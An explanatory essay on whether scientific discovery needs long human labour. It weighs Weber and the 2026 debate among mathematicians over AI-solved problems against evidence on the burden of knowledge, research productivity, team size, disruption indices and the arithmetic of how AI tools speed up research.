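# Does Scientific Progress Need Arduous Human Effort? What Cheaper Discovery Does to Research

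## The question and the terms it needs

Scientific progress occurs when research expands what people know and can do. Most accounts of it emphasize hard work, with years of study followed by years on a problem and no guarantee of a result. Economists, historians and scientists disagree about whether progress needs that work or has only come with it so far. The disagreement sharpened in 2026, when AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Pagel recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that these included the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers.

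Arduous effort is long, difficult work by a person, either in training or on a single problem. The classic argument that science needs it is *Science as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919), a lecture that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in Munich in 1917. Weber told students that only a strict specialist could now achieve anything lasting in science, and that ideas normally grow "only on the soil of very hard work". He acknowledged that amateurs had supplied many of the best hypotheses and that work could not force an idea to come. But he thought that researchers would be worse off if they handed all their routine calculation to "mechanical assistants".

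Mathematicians have recently restated the conviction. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that years of training have always developed a person's understanding and ability to ask new questions, as well as producing answers. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, goes further, arguing that mathematics advances through the process, with its detours and companionship, and that the final result matters less. These mathematicians value slow work because it yields something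 beyond the answer, not because it is hard.

Their opponents argue from the purpose of research. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a site where mathematicians discuss AI, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász writes that the goal is to advance public knowledge and understanding. A rewarding experience for the researcher is welcome but is not the goal. He asks the reader to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but decline because they value running the experiments. He also draws a comparison with a coachman who objects to the first cars because he thinks the real purpose of travel is the scenery. Juhász objects to deliberately ruling out a faster route, but he still wants people to keep learning and exploring mathematics, and he notes that anyone can study a readable proof from a machine.

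On this view, research took long labour in the past because of the tools available then. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, recalls that employers prized people who could multiply large numbers in their heads until machines made the skill a curiosity. Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, extends the argument to biology and materials science, where he says AI tools remove obstacles to solving many other problems and scientists move from solving puzzles to posing questions. Kohli works for a company that builds such tools, but Juhász, who does not and who admits to fearing for mathematicians' jobs, makes the same argument.

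Both sides can accept that most great discoveries took long work. One side sees that work as part of the achievement, while the other sees it as a large part of the cost of discovery, meaning all the human hours, equipment, computing and checking used to obtain one new result.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Discovery needs arduous effort" runs together four claims, and any of them can fail while the others stand.

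The training claim is that researchers must spend years reaching the knowledge frontier, the edge of what people in a field know, before they can add to it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) credits the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who co-wrote the paper) with the argument that each generation has more to learn before it can push the frontier outward. He calls this the burden of knowledge.

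The labour claim is that even a fully trained person needs months or years to make each discovery of any importance. A veteran who settles a question in an afternoon after thirty years in the field is a counterexample to the labour claim but not to the training claim. Weber's gifted amateur, who had the idea without the training, is the reverse case.

The insight claim is that the work changes the person who does it. Gowers (2026) gives a small example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about eleven he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but along the way he found a pattern in the successive differences of cubes and higher powers. When his teachers reached that topic years later, he understood it far better than he otherwise would have. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) makes the same case for whole careers, arguing that the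 years mathematicians spent learning to prove things gave them the judgement they now need to decide which mathematics is worth doing.

Defenders of the insight claim have to show more than that hard work produced understanding. They also have to show that nothing else would have produced it and that the work had to take so long. Reading, testing and simplifying a proof that a machine found is also work. How much this gap in the argument matters depends on what a person wants from research. Gowers describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He declined to sign the declaration partly because it seemed to him to treat the second aim as the right one.

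According to the signal claim, colleagues can treat the years of effort behind a result as a sign that it deserves their attention. The Fields medallists write that the solution of a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights", and Braverman observes that proving a difficult theorem for the most part settled its significance too. When proofs take little effort, a difficult theorem can be proved without settling whether it matters. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, doubts that the signal was ever accurate. The best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems, yet Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a company, says that in his own most original paper the proofs were easy and the hard part was finding the right definitions. He built his reputation on a different paper, which used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

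The signal claim also differs from the other three because it describes a convention, which people can change. Braverman wants mathematicians to change it by openly deciding what they value, now that difficulty no longer determines this.

### One person, many people, machines

Much of the labour in science is shared among many people, although the popular picture of arduous effort has only one person in it. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Many people wrote its proof over decades, and it runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The Fields medallists, who argue for the other side, also describe collective labour. They write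 that after someone solves a famous problem, a community discusses the solution, gives talks on it and simplifies it until a student can learn it from a textbook.

Machines also do some of the work of research, and what they do may differ from what people would have done. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, argues that AI can do things in research that people cannot do even in groups. If so, the fact that many people once did a job is a poor guide to what the job requires.

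If a result takes ten thousand hours of calculation, someone or something must do that calculation. It does not follow that a human must do it, still less that one person must spend five working years on it. To show that a human must do this arduous work, one needs the further premise that a person doing it produces something that a machine doing it would not. The insight claim, if true, supplies that premise. The signal claim supplies a weaker version, which holds only as long as colleagues treat effort as a mark of worth. The training and labour claims do not supply it, because they concern how much work is needed, not who or what does it.

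The practical question is often about the division of labour, or who does which task within a research team or across a field. Answering it requires a list of the tasks.

### Research as a chain of tasks

A typical project consists of choosing a question, reading what others have found, calculating or experimenting, checking the result and writing it up. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide the middle of this process more finely, into generating a question, generating an idea, generating a design and testing it. In their example, a team is looking for a drug. The team's question arises because a protein malfunctions and no known molecule binds to it. To generate an idea, the team combines existing knowledge to identify a family of molecules that might contain an answer, and sets the criteria for success. The design stage produces particular molecules to try, and the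 test is a physical trial of whether one of them binds. Real projects also return to earlier stages, as when a scientist working on the design learns something that leads her to change the question.

Some of these tasks are codifiable, meaning that someone can specify them well enough for a machine to do them. *Automating the practice of science*, a January 2025 paper by Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, lists four things that make a research task hard to automate. The task's inputs may be scarce or unreliable, it may require too much computation, it may need delicate hardware, as when an experimenter records from inside a living brain, or its goal may be a matter of taste that nobody can specify. Choosing a research question is hard to automate for the first and last of these reasons, since researchers draw on colleagues' opinions, the news and funding announcements, and weigh these by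 what they and their society care about. Which tasks can be automated changes over time, however. Musslick and colleagues note that cheap data and faster computers made it practical for machine learning to find equations that fit a set of measurements, a task that had long depended on computationally intensive searches.

Because the tasks form a chain, speeding up one of them may do little for the whole project. The slowest task, which limits the project's speed, is the bottleneck. The blogger dynomight's *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), which discusses mathematics done with AI, lists inventing theorems, proving them, writing and reorganising among the steps. It draws a comparison with air travel. If planes flew ten times faster, the trip from a flat in London to a friend's place in Rome would not be nearly ten times shorter, because the traveller would still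 have to get to the airport and wait. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a team's overall productivity is the product of its productivity at each of the four stages, so a team that cannot test anything discovers nothing, however many good designs it has.

They also assume that human judgement will remain indispensable at some of the stages, at least for the next ten years or so. They define judgement as the ability to tell which facts and possibilities about the world matter, in practice and by one's values. They therefore treat AI as a tool that makes scientists more productive, and leave out full automation. Because the need for human judgement is a premise of their March 2026 model, the model cannot be evidence for it.

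### Pace, direction and distribution

Economists sum up the speed of the whole enterprise in one identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers producing it, so progress equals research productivity times the number of researchers by definition. Bloom and colleagues (2020) note that many models of long-run economic growth take this form, with economic growth as the measure of progress. The identity helps separate changes in the number of researchers from changes in their productivity. If 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, research productivity is 0.02 percentage points per researcher. If 200 researchers achieve the same 2% a generation later, research productivity has halved, even though yields are growing just as fast.

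The calculation depends on two choices, one of which is the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, so a field with a constant number of researchers has to keep growing at the same percentage rate for its research productivity to hold steady. Agrawal and colleagues adopt the measure but call it demanding. If the imaginary crop goes from 100 to 102 units in one year and, much later, from 200 to 203 in another, with 100 researchers both times, the improvement falls from 2% to 1.5%. Research productivity falls too, even though each researcher now adds more grain than before.

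The other choice is how to count researchers. If we count people, a tool that helps the same people discover more raises research productivity. But for the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. By that method, a laboratory that spends a million dollars on computing, in a country where skilled workers earn $100,000, has added ten researchers without hiring anyone. The same tool can therefore count as higher productivity or as more input.

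The figure also doesn't identify a cause. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) contrasts people who blame funding agencies and universities for weak returns to research with economists who think discoveries have become harder to make. Either problem would lower the figure, but a new tool would help much more with one than with the other.

The left-hand side of the identity is the pace of science, and the identity has no term for direction, meaning which questions researchers work on. A tool can change direction without anyone intending it, if researchers move towards the problems it handles well. Narrowing is a fall in the range of topics or papers that a research community works on or cites. The two camps already disagree about this in mathematics. The Fields medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground", while Juhász replies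 that most solved problems open up deeper ones.

The identity also leaves out who gets the results, the income, the credit and the careers. A tool that doubles the pace might help beginners most, or the best-placed experts, or the company that owns it. Unequal gains are not new. Gallagher complained that, in mathematics before AI could prove much, more and more prizes, worth larger and larger sums, were going to a small number of people and institutions.

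### Telling a tool's effect from everything else

When a tool arrives, budgets also grow and fashions shift, and the laboratories that adopt the tool first may already have been better. To account for this, many studies of research use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group.

Take two invented groups of laboratories, of which only one gets a new instrument.

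| | Papers per laboratory, year before | Papers per laboratory, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instrument | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Without it | 8 | 11 | +3 |

Someone who looked only at the laboratories with the instrument would credit it with six extra papers. Someone who compared the two groups afterwards would say five, which ignores the head start of two. Difference-in-differences takes the second change from the first:

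(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3

The three papers that the other laboratories gained are an estimate of what would have happened without the instrument, and the remaining three are the instrument's estimated effect.

The estimate assumes that, without the instrument, both groups would have gained the same number of papers, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can rerun the year without the instrument to test this, so researchers check whether the groups' output changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If both groups would instead have grown by the same percentage, the laboratories with the instrument would have reached 13.75 papers without it, and the estimated effect would shrink to 2.25.

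The tool must also not affect the comparison group. Suppose that some researchers left the laboratories without the instrument because of it, and that those laboratories published 11 papers but would otherwise have published 12. The comparison should then use an increase of four papers for those laboratories, which makes the instrument's effect on its owners two papers instead of the three given by the simple calculation.

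## The evidence that discoveries take long human labour

Benjamin Jones makes the fullest argument that discovery takes long human labour, and his idea of a burden of knowledge underlies the training claim. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2005) starts from the observations that nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, so a would-be innovator has to study first, and that the frontier moves.

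### The burden of knowledge

Knowledge is harder to hand down than property. Parents can leave a factory to their children, but each child has to learn chemistry from the beginning, at a limited rate and in a limited lifetime. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

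An innovator can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of her life for research. Or she can learn a narrower field, but then she will need help to carry out some of her own ideas. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. The project lagged, and probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how to take the next step.

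Jones turned this into a mathematical model in which all knowledge lies around a circle. One stretch of the circle might be electronics and another biochemistry. An innovator chooses a stretch of breadth b. Knowledge has the same depth D at every point, so she has to learn b × D, and her education costs

E = (b × D)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost climbs as she learns more. When an idea comes to her, it requires expertise over a stretch of random breadth k. If k is no greater than b, she can carry out the idea alone. Otherwise she needs at least one teammate.

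If an innovator masters a fifth of the circle when the depth is 10, she learns 2 units. If the depth doubles, a successor can learn 4 units to cover the same fifth, or learn 2 and cover only a tenth. The first innovator could work alone on an idea that requires 15% of the circle, but a successor who covers only a tenth needs a partner.

Longer education would not by itself show that the burden is growing, because in Jones's model people also study for longer when ideas become more valuable, as happens when the market grows. More specialisation and teamwork would be stronger evidence, because they increase only if the burden grows fast enough. Jones also predicts that fields with deeper knowledge will have narrower specialists and larger teams but not longer educations, because people choose fields by their expected earnings after training costs.

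He tested these predictions on patents, using the ages of 55,000 inventors. The age at first innovation rose by 0.6 years per decade. American teams grew by 17% per decade, which doubles their size in about 44 years, and his measure of specialisation rose by 6% per decade. Teams were larger and specialists narrower in fields where more knowledge lay behind each patent, yet inventors in different fields started at similar ages. The similar starting ages support the model because most people would have guessed that fields with more knowledge to learn need longer training.

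### Later achievements and larger teams

In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Jones worked out how old people were when they did research that won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics, or made inventions listed in almanacs of technology. Their mean age rose by about six years over the 20th century, or by about eight after he adjusted for field and country of birth. Einstein and the physicist Paul Dirac both made major contributions at 26, but only 7% of the sample had a great achievement by that age. Another 42% had theirs in their thirties and 30% in their forties.

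A rival explanation is that the whole population aged during the century, so there were more older researchers to make discoveries. Jones compared the innovators with athletes who broke world records or won baseball's most valuable player award, since the training that athletes need presumably did not grow in the same way. The athletes' ages showed no upward trend. But he concedes that this comparison cannot settle the matter. Nobody over 40 had ever won the baseball award or broken a track and field record, so a growing number of fifty-year-olds could not have affected the athletes' figures.

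Jones therefore built a statistical model. The chance that a great innovation comes from a given age group depends, in this model, on the group's share of the population multiplied by its average potential to innovate. Using population figures, he estimated how each group's potential had changed. He found that great innovators began making major contributions at about age 23 at the start of the century and about 31 by the end. They did not make up for the late start by producing more after middle age. People were also finishing their doctorates later, which accounted for part of the delay.

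These results support the training claim well, but they are weaker evidence for the labour claim because Jones recorded people's ages, not how long they spent on the problem. Some delays in scientific careers also have causes other than having more to learn. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health, a large funder of medical research. The average age at which researchers with PhDs won their first grant from the agency rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. That is a much faster rise than the one Jones found among inventors, and competition for money probably explains some of it.

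Teams have grown in academic research as well as in patenting. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The burden of knowledge predicts such a rise, but expensive shared equipment and cheaper communication would also encourage people to work together.

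### Falling research productivity

If researchers start later and know less outside their specialities, each of them should produce less. This may explain why Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in industry after industry. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

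*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, reports the figures and then disputes what they mean. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. Yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research devoted to them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the economy, research effort has grown by a factor of 20 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

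How much harder chip research seems to have become depends on the unit of progress. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies a chip's density about three million times. The latest doubling therefore added about 1.5 million times as many transistors to a given area as the earliest, with only 18 times the researchers. Percentages are useful for explaining economic growth, but they don't show that any single advance now takes a person more work. The count of researchers actually measures spending, so some of the increase may have gone to equipment.

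Other economists deny that ideas have become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth in output, and Asterisk points out that good ideas can fail to reach the market. If plant breeders invented better seeds and farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two steps by tracking the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

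The newer patents may cover smaller ideas. According to Asterisk, which describes an earlier version of the study, Fort and colleagues therefore also counted breakthrough patents, which are worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977, but the average patent's stock market value fell. Wording is an indirect guide to importance, and firms' reasons for patenting can change, so this evidence does not refute Bloom and colleagues, but it does make it risky to treat their figures as a measure of how hard discovery is.

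*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, offers another possible explanation for slow growth despite extensive research. Output became more responsive to research spending over the period, but new ideas also seem to have made rivals' technologies obsolete more quickly. Firms could then need more and more research to stay ahead of one another, even if ideas had not become harder to find.

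### Prizewinners who started slowly

Evidence on how the best scientists trained complicates the idea that great work comes from the longest and most concentrated effort. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions, and compared the very best adults with people just below them.

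Among 330 Nobel laureates and 1,595 nominees who had not won in physics and chemistry, the future laureates' work ranked lower for citations in the early years. Similarly, 45 German laureates were less likely than 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become full professors. They had also studied or worked in more fields besides their own.

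Güllich and colleagues express these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in a group usually differ. In science, the laureates had practised more outside their discipline, by 0.58 standard deviations, and had progressed more slowly early on, by 0.41. These differences are moderate, and the groups overlap considerably. The researchers hypothesize that people who try several fields may find one that suits them better, learn to learn more flexibly, or run less risk of burning out.

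The review does not show that the laureates worked less, because for science it has no tally of hours and measures early progress by citations, scholarships and professorships. Practising in two other fields also takes effort. Güllich and colleagues note that many world-class performers practised a considerable amount in their own discipline, and that many were already better than most of their peers when young. In sport, which has the best figures, athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as all other athletes to reach senior ones. The review is evidence against early, narrow specialisation, which is only one form of arduous effort.

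The comparison also has a statistical problem. Suppose scientists receive Nobel nominations either for decades of prominence or for one outstanding discovery. Those who lacked early prominence would appear in the data only if they had made such a discovery, so they would win more often than the other nominees, even if an early lead helped scientists in general. Güllich and colleagues argue that two other statistical explanations would not account for a negative relationship between early and later performance, but this kind of selection could produce one.

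Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026), however, reports on a study of a broader group, in which hardly any scientists who published little early on rose to the top. The study, from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, followed 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years. The two findings are compatible, since the Polish study measured output instead of prizes, and a future laureate who trails other future nominees may still be far ahead of the average scientist.

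### Beginners and veterans

If reaching the frontier takes so long, newcomers should contribute little. Several large studies suggest that they contribute something different, although most of this evidence depends on a single measure called the disruption index. For any paper, it sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. The idea is that when a discovery replaces older work, later authors stop citing the older work.

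Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, applied the index to 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020. They defined beginners as authors with no earlier publications. Teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers in every decade and in all 19 disciplines, and they cited more unusual combinations of journals. But the correlation between the share of beginners and disruption was only 0.11, so the share accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption between papers. Papers by such teams received fewer citations overall, though the most disruptive of them were well cited.

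Kamal and Baten acknowledge that their correlation does not establish a cause and that they had no information on authors' earlier training. The second limitation matters most for the burden of knowledge, because they define someone who publishes a first paper in the fourth year of a doctorate as a beginner, even though she has spent most of her life in education.

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study by Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans, published in *Science* in 2026, of the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. The study measured scientists' age from their first publication. As their careers went on, scientists became more likely to connect areas that nobody had connected before, which the researchers call novelty, but less likely to write disruptive papers. The average age of the work they cited also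 rose by about a month for every year of their careers.

An earlier version of this research suggests that such ageing can be slowed. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found that scientists cited newer work if they changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, followed up the point about topics, using 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They estimated how the number of fields F in which a scientist had worked grew with the number of papers N:

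F ~ N^β

Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, while Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist, had 0.23. At those rates, going from 10 papers to 100 multiplies the number of fields by about five for someone like Simon and by less than two for someone like Abbiendi. Disruption fell with age in every group, but late-career generalists were about as disruptive as specialists who were just starting. Generalists also published less, and they became rarer during the 20th century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. That decline is what we would expect if Jones is right, and if the disruption index is sound, it has meant less disruptive research.

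It is doubtful that the index is sound. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that it picks up changes in citation habits, which have many causes. A paper that nobody would call a breakthrough can score 0.33, or (2 − 1) / 3, if only three later papers are relevant and two cite it alone while one cites it with its references. Using the *Science* study's data, they found that the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq, with 57.5%, and Nigeria, with 56%. China had 26.9%, although the average scientist in all three countries had been publishing for a little over five years. The index could fail to compare countries accurately and still work within a career, but they also cite research in which it did not match scientists' assessments of their own work.

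They also object to the *Science* study's causal test. A 1994 legal change ended mandatory retirement for American academics. Cui and colleagues compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after it, and concluded that the change had caused American scientists to cite older work. According to Larrègue and Gingras, the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and was about 0.3 years. In the study's own data, the countries had begun to diverge around 1989, before the law changed, which casts doubt on the parallel trends assumption. In another database, the two critics found almost no difference between the countries after 1995.

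Long careers seem to help researchers connect distant parts of existing knowledge, and this finding about novelty does not depend on the disruption index. The claim that experienced researchers are worse at overturning established ideas has much weaker support.

### From usual to necessary

The case for the training claim holds up against most of these objections. Over the 20th century, people who made major discoveries started later, specialised more and worked in larger teams. But no machine could then do most of the work for them, so their long labour may only reflect the tools they had. Showing that long labour is necessary, and not just usual, would require cases where researchers had another way to do the work and failed because they used it. None of the studies above includes such a comparison.

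The historical samples also leave out people who worked just as long and found nothing, because prizes and patents record only successes. The samples therefore cannot show how much another year of work improves someone's chances of making a discovery.

Jones also proposes a mechanism, parts of which may depend on the tools available. People will still learn at a limited rate, and carrying out an idea will still require knowledge of breadth k. But the model assumes that the innovator and her teammates must hold all of this knowledge in their heads. If software could reliably supply a third of it, a narrower specialist or a smaller team could carry out the same idea. The innovator would still have to know enough to recognise a good idea and to notice when the software was wrong, and the model does not separate that kind of knowledge from the rest.

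The depth of knowledge need not keep growing either. Jones writes it as

D = X^δ

where X is the economy's productivity, and he makes no assumption about whether δ is positive or negative. If δ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in productivity doubles what there is to learn at each point on the circle. If δ is −0.5, the same rise halves it, because new ideas have replaced or simplified the old ones. The trends in specialisation and teamwork suggest that δ has been positive. It could change if people, or machines, became better at simplifying what is already known.

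People may also believe in long labour for reasons that have little to do with the record. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues had participants judge the same poem after telling them it had taken either 4 or 18 hours to write. Those told 18 hours rated it more highly. The researchers found a similar effect with paintings, and another experiment showed that effort had more influence when quality was harder to judge. Ziano and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments in *The Effort Heuristic Revisited* (2023) and got mixed results, so the effect may be weaker or less general than it first appeared. Neither team asked anyone to judge a scientific result. If scientists share this bias, they will tend to overrate slow work most where quality is hardest to assess, and the signal claim will seem more reasonable to them than it is.

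## How a tool lowers the cost of a discovery, and where the saving stops

A better tool can spare researchers some of their work or let them do part of it faster. Because each project then takes less work, they may also start projects they would once have turned down. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects can be and what limits them.

### Testing the best candidates first

Much research is a search through possibilities. A chemist looking for a new drug could make far more molecules than she could test, and nearly all of them would be useless. Agrawal and colleagues see this kind of search as the central challenge at the frontier of science, and AI mainly as a source of predictions to guide it. Prioritised search means using predictions to decide which candidates to test first.

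Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 molecules work and the chemist tests them in random order. The ten that work split the rest into eleven runs of failures, which are equally long on average, so she can expect her first success on test number

(10,000 + 1) / (10 + 1) ≈ 909

Now suppose a program ranks the molecules, and 5 of the 10 that work are in its top 100. If she tests those hundred first, in random order, she can expect her first success on test number

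(100 + 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 17

The program cuts the number of tests by a factor of 54, because 5% of its top hundred molecules work, compared with 0.1% of the whole collection. It does this without being especially accurate, since the other 95 fail and the top hundred includes only half of the molecules that work.

The saving depends on how many working molecules the chemist needs. If she wants all ten, she also has to search the other 9,900, and if the ranking doesn't help there, she will need about 8,350 tests instead of about 9,090, a saving of only 8%. A bad predictor does limited harm. If none of the ten were in the top hundred, she would expect her first success after about 1,000 tests, only 91 more than without the program.

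In an earlier draft of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe how researchers used AI to screen a large collection of compounds and identified a possible antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a particularly troublesome bacterium. They expect such tools to work best where data are plentiful, since AI systems are good at filling gaps between known cases. They think human judgement keeps its advantage where data are sparse.

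### The part that stays slow

Other tools leave the list of tasks alone and speed some of them up. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and a tool makes 600 of those hours' work ten times faster. The project now takes

600/10 + 400 = 460 hours

which makes it about 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if the 600 hours fell to nothing, the project would still take 400 hours, so the gain can never exceed 2.5 times. Computer scientists know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

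gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original work that the tool speeds up and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The gain is largest when the tool speeds up the task that took most of the time, as early computers did in projects dominated by calculation.

The slow tasks originally took up 40% of the project's time and now take up 87%. Making the tool ten times faster again would save only another 54 hours. Halving the time spent on the slow tasks would save 200 hours and make the whole project 3.8 times as fast as it was originally.

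Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. (This is Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom, not Benjamin Jones of the burden of knowledge.) They call tasks "weak links" when all of them are essential and the scarcest limits total output. Their formula, in its simplest form, is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task's term in the sum approaches zero as the amount of that task grows without limit. If every task but one became unlimited, total output would equal the amount of the remaining task.

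The full model also gives each task a weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a σ of 0.5, ten times as much of the first task multiplies output by

1 / (0.6/10 + 0.4) ≈ 2.2

which is the same gain as in the 1,000-hour project. The same logic produces a striking figure for the economy. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Charles Jones has calculated that if machines did an infinite amount of all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 50%.

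Agrawal and colleagues' four-stage model of research has no such ceiling. In it, a tenfold improvement at the design stage makes a team ten times as productive overall. The two approaches are compatible because they describe different kinds of help. Designing molecules faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to test them, but better designs save time at this bottleneck because the team needs fewer tests to find something that works.

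Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, and they may not. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding had once taken half of a researcher's time, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, concludes from the figure that researchers can partly substitute code for other work.

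On the same assumption about time, a standard economic model implies that each researcher produces

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as much research as before. But AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may now ask for software that they would never have bothered to write. Adjusting for length with a rough estimate from an earlier experiment, Kwa gets a gain of between 1.8 and 2.1 times. If enough of the extra code is barely useful, fixed proportions could still be a good description of the work that matters. Kwa thinks this unlikely, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

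### Cheaper projects, more projects

Cutting the hours in each project does not necessarily reduce the hours that people spend on research, because they may take on more projects. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in the number of projects when the cost of a project falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, and the cost falls to a fraction c of its old level, then

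number of projects is multiplied by c^(−ε)

total hours are multiplied by c^(1−ε)

If human hours are the only cost, c is 0.46 in the example above. The table shows what would happen to a field that used to complete 100 such projects a year.

| | Before the tool | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 100 | 147 | 321 |
| Hours on tasks the tool speeds up | 60,000 | 8,800 | 19,200 |
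| Hours on all other tasks | 40,000 | 59,000 | 128,200 |
| Total hours | 100,000 | 67,800 | 147,400 |

Total effort falls by about 32% in one case and rises by about 47% in the other. In both cases, people spend more hours on the tasks the tool does not speed up. If checking results is one of those tasks, it can become the new bottleneck.

The elasticity differs between kinds of research. A foundation with a fixed annual budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, since it funds more projects as they get cheaper and total hours stay the same. The elasticity for a single famous conjecture is close to zero, because it needs to be settled only once. Demand for treatments may be much more elastic, because there are many diseases and few have a cure. A tool can therefore put some researchers out of work while giving others more to do.

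### The pace of AI research

Few studies have measured how AI affects the overall pace of research. MIT disowned one of the best known, Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 study of a materials laboratory, in 2025, so its findings cannot be used. The most detailed recent evidence comes from AI companies, whose researchers use the tools they build.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessors would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company for the assessment. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models,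 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

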